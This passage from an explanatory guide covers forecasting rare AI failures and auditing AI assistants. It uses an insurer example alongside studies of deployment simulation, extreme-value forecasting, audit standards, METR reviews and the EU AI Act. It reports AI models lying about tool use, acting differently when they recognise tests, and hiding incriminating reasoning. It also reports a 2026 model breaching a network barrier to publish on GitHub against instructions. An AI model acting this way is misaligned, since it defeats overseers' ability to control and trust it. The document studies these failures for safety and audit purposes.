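|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did better on the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For 8 of them, its prediction was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was. But this comparison favours the simulation, because it includes only kinds for which assuming no change was clearly wrong. A developer can't know beforehand which kinds those will be.

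For 6 of 9 kinds of disallowed content, the simulation had a lower penalty than estimates based on hard prompts. The average advantage was just statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't count this as confirmation because they corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The rate was forecast to fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but it rose to 35.2, 21 times the forecast.

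The audit for new misbehaviour handled the same problem better. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that the audit would have caught it before the model's release. It was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in the period, so this result is weak evidence of how many other kinds an audit might miss.

For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that any new kind occurred in at most about 1 in 35,000 replies. This assumes that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times, and one retrospective success isn't enough to establish that.

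### Imperfect simulation or changed conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the live system, or because people ask the new model different things. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The model and conversations were the same, so any difference between the rewritten and live replies had to come from the simulation or chance. To isolate the effect of the changed conversations, they then compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies in GPT-5.2's conversations with those in its own.

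The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed.

The insurer can run the same check before it changes models. If it replays last week's questions with its current model and gets a 3% error rate when the live rate was 6%, it should fix the simulation before using it to make forecasts.

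Replayed conversations should be recent, because misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. The model's users may not be the cause of the weekly variation, since OpenAI also changed its system prompts during those periods.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its next step depends on what its tools return. An unreleased agent can't safely use the real tools, since it could do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's programming agent.

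The simulator worked much better when it had the original record, a copy of the program code from the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4 compared real and simulated records and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated record 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the researchers had tuned the simulator against GPT-5.4 over eight rounds, and another judge might detect different flaws.

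A simulator that relies on old records can also reproduce the way tools used to behave. If the insurer's booking tool now sends an assessor immediately, but every recorded response is "saved as draft", the simulator will probably return "saved as draft" again.

OpenAI has since used the method on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, under the same conditions. The system card's overview doesn't compare this result with rates after release. OpenAI later added to the card's alignment section that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

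### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside examiners can't normally read a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT models. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

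Predictions from the public data were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. The public data also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. These predictions are useful for roughly ranking problems but too imprecise for checking a limit such as the insurer's 2%.

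Predictions from public data were least accurate for misbehaviour connected with agents, such as lying about tools, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for six such kinds of misbehaviour than for the rest. They also report an average factor of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misalignment, including these six. The two figures are hard to reconcile, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

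An insurer launching its first assistant has no conversations to replay either. It could start with transcripts of phone calls to its staff, although people probably phrase questions differently for a clerk than for a machine.

### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer in testing than it is. To look for evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of the model classify each record as a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment, and for any reasoning about graders or oversight.

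| Records of GPT-5.2 | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about graders or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
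| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29% |

The copy identified nearly every ordinary test, but replayed conversations were almost as hard to recognise as real ones. It seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions, some of which testers might be able to remove. Recognising a test when asked also doesn't prove that the model behaves differently in it. The model's reasoning is better evidence of that, and in the scheming and reward-hacking tests, the researchers' monitors more often judged that thoughts about being tested had affected the model's decisions.

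In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. In an actual forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversations, and it might detect the difference in style. Written reasoning may also become less informative in newer models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

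### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, is one way to estimate rarer failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used it to forecast the worst case among far more requests than they had tested.

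Their method doesn't need any test to fail. For each test request, it uses the probability p that the model's reply would be harmful, which can be above zero even if the model has always refused so far. They convert p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher p gives a higher ψ. If S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, the method assumes that its logarithm follows a straight line among the highest scores:

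ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to rarer requests. Suppose one request in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of making the insurer's assistant send an assessor to the wrong address, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. If p is that chance, −ln p falls by a quarter between these two points, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the line continues, −ln p falls by another quarter each time requests become ten times rarer, so one request in a million has at least a 5% chance of causing the error.

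The researchers tested this mainly by asking Claude models from 2024 for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their tests of the worst request, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

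In most of these tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other harmful reply. Angell and colleagues found a cheaper way to estimate the probability of any harmful reply. They alter the model's internal states to make it less safe, collect its replies, and give each one a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

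Suppose 100 of the altered model's 500 replies are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 100 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.02%, which is an average of one in 5,000. This technique, called importance sampling, matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, but it requires access to the model's weights.

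Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case among unseen requests, and the predictions were accurate. The requests were 309 questions, each reworded 25 ways. They divided the rewordings at random, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to check it. Almost every question therefore had rewordings in both parts, so the result doesn't show that the method works for new subjects.

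Even rewording a request can change the risk enormously. The estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million when the researchers asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% when they asked "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" If the insurer tests only one wording of each question, it could miss a dangerous wording.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later checked the forecasts using toxic prompts that real people had written in WildChat. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested.

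The analysis explains why the method's forecasts can be too high in one study and too low in another. Chance variation in the top ten scores tends to push the forecast up. But if the test set lacks a rare and dangerous kind of request, the line describes only ordinary requests, and the forecast can be far too low. In one experiment, 0.32% of prompts were specially optimised attacks. At that rate, a test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, while 891 prompts in use have a 94% chance of containing at least one.

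Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst cases follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model can learn to lower its scores without becoming safer, for example by misbehaving later in its reply, so an operator should also check it with measurements not used in training.

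### Uses absent from past data

All these methods can cover uses that are rare but already occur. If the insurer draws 3,000 customer questions at random and finds no failures, the 0.1% bound on the overall failure rate takes beehive questions into account, even if the sample contained none. This holds as long as customers keep asking the same mix of questions.

A use that didn't exist when the insurer drew the sample is different. Suppose a share s of future questions is of such a kind, and the assistant may fail on all of them. The bound on the overall failure rate then becomes:

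(1 − s) × 0.1% + s

If a new pet policy accounts for 1% of questions, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. That share, s, can't be estimated from old conversations. The Good–Turing estimate of unseen uses doesn't provide it either, because it assumes that the mix of questions stays the same.

Deployment simulation has the same limit. Williams and colleagues say their forecasts are conditional on the conversations they sampled, and warn against treating the results as evidence about models with substantially new abilities or tools. Extrapolating from the highest test scores is no better, because a new kind of request may not follow the same trend.

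OpenAI met this problem in 2026 with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during internal use that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the task's own instructions called for publishing them on GitHub, a public site for program code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the barrier that blocked outside access, then published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when blocked, so their records would contain few examples of what happens when a model keeps trying.

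OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that reads the whole task and can stop it, then restored limited access. This worked because few people were using the model and the company was watching what the model did. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) similarly argues that some failures inevitably appear only in the full range of real use.

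For the pet policy, the insurer could let a few hundred customers ask questions and have a clerk check each answer before it goes out. As with flood answers after the storm, if the clerk checked 149 answers to randomly chosen questions and all were correct, that would be enough to certify the 2% target. If some were wrong, the insurer would need to check more answers or get a better assistant before it stopped the checks.

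## Turning runtime checks and tests into audit evidence

Suppose a bank wants to sell the insurer's policies and let its own customers use the assistant. Before signing, the bank hires an auditor to examine the insurer's claim that at most 5% of delivered answers are wrong. The insurer aims for 2% but promises outsiders 5% because the auditor will test the claim on a sample, which can only support a limit somewhat above the true error rate.

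### What makes information evidence

ISO 19011, the international guideline for auditing management systems, defines audit evidence as records, statements of fact and other information that are relevant to the audit's criteria and can be verified. International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500), which auditors of company accounts follow, distinguishes the quantity of evidence (sufficiency) from its quality (relevance and reliability). Under ISA 500, more evidence may not make up for poor quality.

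Evidence is relevant if it bears on the claim. A detector's AUROC of 0.95 is barely relevant to a claim about how many delivered answers are wrong, because AUROC doesn't measure that.

Under ISA 500, evidence is generally more reliable if the auditor obtains it directly or from an independent source, and documents are generally more reliable than spoken statements. A manager's assurance that staff check answers every week is therefore weaker evidence than dated grading sheets, and grades from the auditor's own staff are stronger than both.

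The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim and on the risk that it is false. A sample large enough to support a 5% limit may be far too small to support a 2% limit.

ISA 500 also describes reperformance, in which the auditor independently repeats a procedure the company performed. A language model can answer the same question differently the second time, so the auditor should regrade the saved answers. New answers would show only how the assistant behaves now.

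### An evidence file for one claim

The insurer must first state its claim precisely: "From 1 to 30 November 2026, at most 5% of the answers that the assistant delivered without a flag had a loss above 0.5." This claim doesn't cover the answers that clerks wrote after a flag, so the bank would have to ask about those separately.

| Item | What the insurer puts in the file | What an auditor would try |
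|---|---|---|
| Declared scope | Permitted subjects, policies, languages and dates | Look for delivered answers outside the scope that the insurer left out of its count |
| Error definition | The error threshold and grading instructions, dated before grading began | Check the edit history for later changes |
| Versions | Model, system prompt, policy documents, tools, detector and cut-off | Look for changes during the month |
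| Calibration record | The graded answers, how staff chose them, and every detector and cut-off they tried | Rerun the calculation and ask about failed attempts |
| Logs | Every question, answer, score, flag and later correction | Compare the number of entries with the web server's own count |
| Check of unflagged answers | A random sample with its grades | Draw another sample and regrade the first |
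| Out-of-scope tests | The questions, the results and who wrote them | Write new questions that the developers have never seen |
| Known gaps | Conditions that nobody has tested | Search complaints for gaps that are missing from the list |

The dates matter because someone who has already seen the grades can choose a convenient definition, for example by raising the error threshold. To avoid a similar temptation, OpenAI's researchers registered their forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

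### A random check of 500 unflagged answers

The check of unflagged answers is the most important item in the file because it is the only one that measures the claimed error rate directly. At the end of November, a program randomly selects 500 of the month's unflagged answers. Claims handlers grade them, which takes 25 hours at three minutes each, and find 10 errors.

The observed error rate is 2%, with an exact binomial 95% confidence interval of 1.0% to 3.6%. At 9,000 delivered answers a day, the detector misses about 180 errors a day, and could plausibly miss from 87 to 328.

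The claim sets only an upper limit, so the auditor can use a one-sided bound. At 95% confidence that bound is 3.4%, which is below the claimed limit of 5%. The same sample would not support a limit of 2%.

The check also estimates the detector's recall. If clerks confirm that 420 of a day's 1,000 flagged answers are wrong, the detector catches 420 of about 600 errors, or 70%. Given the confidence interval for the missed errors, recall could be anywhere from 56% to 83%.

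### How an auditor would attack the file

The auditor would probably start by checking the grades. The claim fails if at least 17 of the 500 answers are wrong. The claims handlers found 10 errors, so the claim fails if they overlooked seven more among the 490 answers they passed. If they overlooked exactly seven and the auditor regrades 100 of the 490, the auditor has a 20% chance of drawing none of them. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one, the auditor has to regrade 170.

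Suppose next that the supplier replaced the model on 16 November. Half of the sampled answers come from each version, with 2 errors before the change and 8 after it. The upper bound for the new version is about 5.7%. The claim is still true of November as a whole, but the file doesn't support it for the new version, which is the one the bank will be using.

The insurer might not know about such a change. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, write that each company in an AI supply chain can usually see only the parts it manages. Using an open model wouldn't solve this problem, because the software around it can remain hidden. Neumann and Singh also explain why checking the parts one at a time is not enough. In their example, an employee tells a workplace chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late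 nights, a second service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and the system files a formal report, even though each part may have worked as designed.

Missing log entries can be just as damaging. If the web server counted 300,000 questions in November but the detector's log has only 291,000 entries, 9,000 answers may have gone out without a score, and none of them could have been in the sample. If all 9,000 were wrong, the month's error rate would be 4.9%, even if the rate among the logged answers was exactly 2%. The insurer has to explain the gap or sample those answers from another record.

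For the out-of-scope tests, the auditor could write 30 new questions close to the boundary. If the insurer's tests suggest that the filter misses at most 2% of forbidden questions but it misses three of these 30, something is wrong, because a filter with a 2% miss rate would miss three or more only about 2% of the time. Most likely, the original questions were easier or the developers had tuned the filter to them.

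If the insurer tried five detectors and reported only the one that passed, the final calculation in the calibration record would not show it, so the auditor also needs the records of the other four.

### Why the number of flags proves little

Suppose the insurer reports that flags fell from 1,000 a day in October to 700 in November. Two very different changes could explain this:

| Situation | Errors per day | Flagged errors | False alarms | Total flags | Error rate among delivered answers | Expected errors in a sample of 500 |
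|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 600 | 420 | 580 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 10 |
| November, better assistant | 130 | 91 | 609 | 700 | 0.4% | 2 |
| November, weaker detector | 600 | 200 | 500 | 700 | 4.3% | 22 |

The two November cases have the same number of flags, but customers receive ten times as many wrong answers in the second. Checking a random sample of unflagged answers would easily distinguish the two cases.

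Auditors can also test a search that has found little by checking whether it finds errors they already know about. When Anthropic widened its search for break-ins by its models, the new search found all four known incidents again. This is better evidence than a count alone, but four successes out of four are compatible with a recall as low as 47% at 95% confidence. The four incidents also came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, so they were probably more alike than incidents elsewhere would be. While collecting material to share with the evaluation group METR, Anthropic had come across the records that its first search missed. An outside examiner's request can therefore expose a gap before the examiner has read anything.

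### Levels of assurance

An auditor's report should state how much of the evidence the auditor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable models. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. At higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation. At the highest level, they can rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusions.

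Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they describe as the best of current practice, as a starting point for all such developers. They say the leading companies should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. That level requires more access to private information and relies less on the company's statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible.

The same distinction applies to the insurer's file, even though the insurer is not a model developer. An auditor who regrades answers from the insurer's logs no longer has to trust the insurer's graders, but still has to trust that the logs are genuine.

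Because audit evidence can go out of date, the proposal also says that findings should come with the conditions under which they hold, and should lapse automatically when a key condition is no longer met. Brundage and colleagues would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly. For the insurer, a new model or new policy wording would suspend the 5% claim until staff had graded a new sample.

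Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if companies adopted its proposal. This is a reason for some caution about the paper's estimate of how much auditing the industry needs, but not for rejecting the proposal.

### Internal audit

A company can also have its own auditors, who report directly to the board instead of to the managers whose work they examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the work of such a team into three levels. The last column gives an equivalent for the insurer:

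| Level | What the auditors examine | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's behaviour and abilities | Fast | High | Regrading delivered answers |
| System | Logging, access controls, monitoring and response to incidents | Moderately fast | Medium | Comparing the detector's log with the server's count |
| Governance | Who can approve, stop or override a release | Slowly | Low | Checking who can change the cut-off |

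These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the reasoning is plausible. Gomez and colleagues cite roughly 110 days between major model releases. At that rate, a company that audited its model once a year would release about three more models before the next audit, while its rules for approving a release might not change at all.

The team can be in-house, outsourced or a mixture. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists and decides who sees which information. Outsiders are more independent, but every additional person with access to sensitive technical material is a security risk. The company could reduce that risk by letting auditors read the material only in a controlled room or for a limited time.

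An insurer with one assistant could have its existing internal auditors draw the monthly sample and compare the logs, as long as the team that runs the assistant can't choose which answers the auditors see. It doesn't need a separate department for this.

### Auditing as statistical monitoring

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, a position paper by Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), goes further and treats auditing as a statistical problem. An auditor would write each requirement as a measurable constraint, then continuously estimate the risk that the system violates it. For the insurer, the constraint would be that at most 5% of delivered answers are wrong, and the auditor could monitor it with a betting test on a random stream of graded answers.

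The approach depends on choosing the right constraint. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The tool's developer replied that its scores were calibrated across groups. A later analysis with an auditing program supported both sides, because each had used a different definition of fairness.

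The insurer could have the same dispute over its detector. Suppose the detector catches 80% of wrong answers and falsely flags 10% of correct ones for every kind of question, but 6% of ordinary answers and 30% of flood answers are wrong. Then 34% of its flags on ordinary answers would be correct, compared with 77% on flood answers. The detector would pass an audit that requires equal false-alarm rates but fail one that requires its flags to be equally trustworthy for both kinds of question.

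Vadlamani and colleagues argue for a programme of research and do not test a complete system. They would count an audit as a success if developers use its findings to produce a model that passes. The second audit needs new questions, because a model given the same test again may pass only because the developers fixed the examples they saw.

Such monitoring also supports some claims much better than others. An auditor can sample 500 answers about flood limits and count the wrong ones, but nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe from that sample.

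### METR's judgement on a risk report

Companies that develop leading models now make claims of this harder kind, and outside reviewers have begun to judge the evidence for them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that as of July the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Three of the argument's eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company has considered the relevant threats well enough. The report also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

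Three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

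Someone can agree with a conclusion and still find the evidence for it insufficient. An auditor might likewise believe that the insurer's error rate is about 2% but reject a sample of 50 answers with no errors, because that leaves an upper bound of 5.8%. The doubt about detection is more serious than a small sample, because using a method more often adds very little if it would probably give the same reassuring result at a higher level of risk.

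The review rests on limited evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the public report could not have reached that conclusion. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

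METR has made similar judgements about the risk that AI will automate research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. For the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A threshold is hard to audit if two informed parties can interpret it differently, however much evidence they share.

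### Access, independence and cost

Outside evaluators often depend on the developer for most of their evidence. When METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on background information about earlier models and on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few of its own tests during ten working days of access. METR received no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. By the standards of ISA 500, much of this is relevant evidence from an interested source.

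Giving evaluators more access doesn't necessarily let anyone else check their results. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions about risk and disclose whether important findings depended on redacted material. But much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't decide between them without seeing it.

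Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' statements about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly evaluator. Cotra admits that full openness isn't practical, and that METR itself did not publish the prompts and code from one investigation.

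Critics also doubt whether METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges says that METR is understaffed, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that METR's staff would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

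The reviews show that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic in public, which is some evidence against the harshest reading. The objection about authority still stands, since an evaluator has little power in a serious disagreement if the company can send it away. Brundage and colleagues suggest compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want alternatives to the usual arrangement, in which the company pays its own auditor. In the insurer's example, the bank pays the auditor, which avoids that problem.

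Review time is a weaker objection for the insurer than for a model developer. Grading 500 answers and regrading 170 takes about 34 hours a month, while reading 1,000 flags takes 50 hours every day. But the hours grow with the number of separate claims. If the bank wanted the same assurance for each of five languages, the insurer would need about five samples of 500 answers.

### What the EU AI Act requires

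The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties concerning evidence on high-risk AI systems. Most of them fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and some on the deployer, which uses it:

| Subject | What the Act requires | Matching items in the evidence file |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable misuse (Article 9) | The provider assesses risks from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and tests against metrics and probability thresholds defined beforehand | Scope, error definition, out-of-scope tests |
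| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The system records events automatically, and the provider and deployer keep the logs they control for at least six months | Logs |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | The system is appropriately accurate throughout its life, and its instructions state the accuracy levels and the metrics used | Calibration record, check of unflagged answers |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | The provider collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan | Monthly samples, known gaps |

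The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A customer's question to an insurance assistant about her tax return fits this definition, even though she does nothing wrong. Article 9 also requires the provider to evaluate risks found through monitoring after sale, including risks from uses that nobody foresaw.

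The Act sets no general maximum error rate, so a provider has to decide what level of accuracy is appropriate and be able to justify it. The six-month minimum for logs may be too short for insurance. If a customer's claim fails eight months after a wrong answer, a company that deleted its logs after six months can no longer find out what the assistant told her.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

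The insurer's assistant is probably not a high-risk system. The insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and the assistant only handles questions and claims under home, motor and travel policies. The bank could still write the same requirements into its contract.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a separate, voluntary code of practice. According to Gomez and colleagues, its eighth commitment requires a signatory to make somebody responsible for assessing whether it manages systemic risks adequately, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code doesn't specify whether an internal auditor or an outside firm has to do the assessment.

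### ISO/IEC standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and companies can be certified against it. It requires the organisation to monitor and evaluate its performance and to carry out internal audits at planned intervals. Its list of controls includes testing, monitoring in operation and event logs. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. Neither standard specifies a maximum error rate. A certificate is therefore evidence that the insurer has a process for checking answers, but the auditor still needs the sample of 500 to find out how many are wrong.

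ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) describes how to measure and report the performance of machine-learning classifiers, such as the detector. It helps two laboratories measure recall the same way, but the insurer has to decide what recall it needs.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't automatically show compliance with the AI Act either. Under Article 40, a high-risk system is presumed to conform only if it follows harmonised European standards whose references appear in the EU's Official Journal, and only for the requirements those standards cover.
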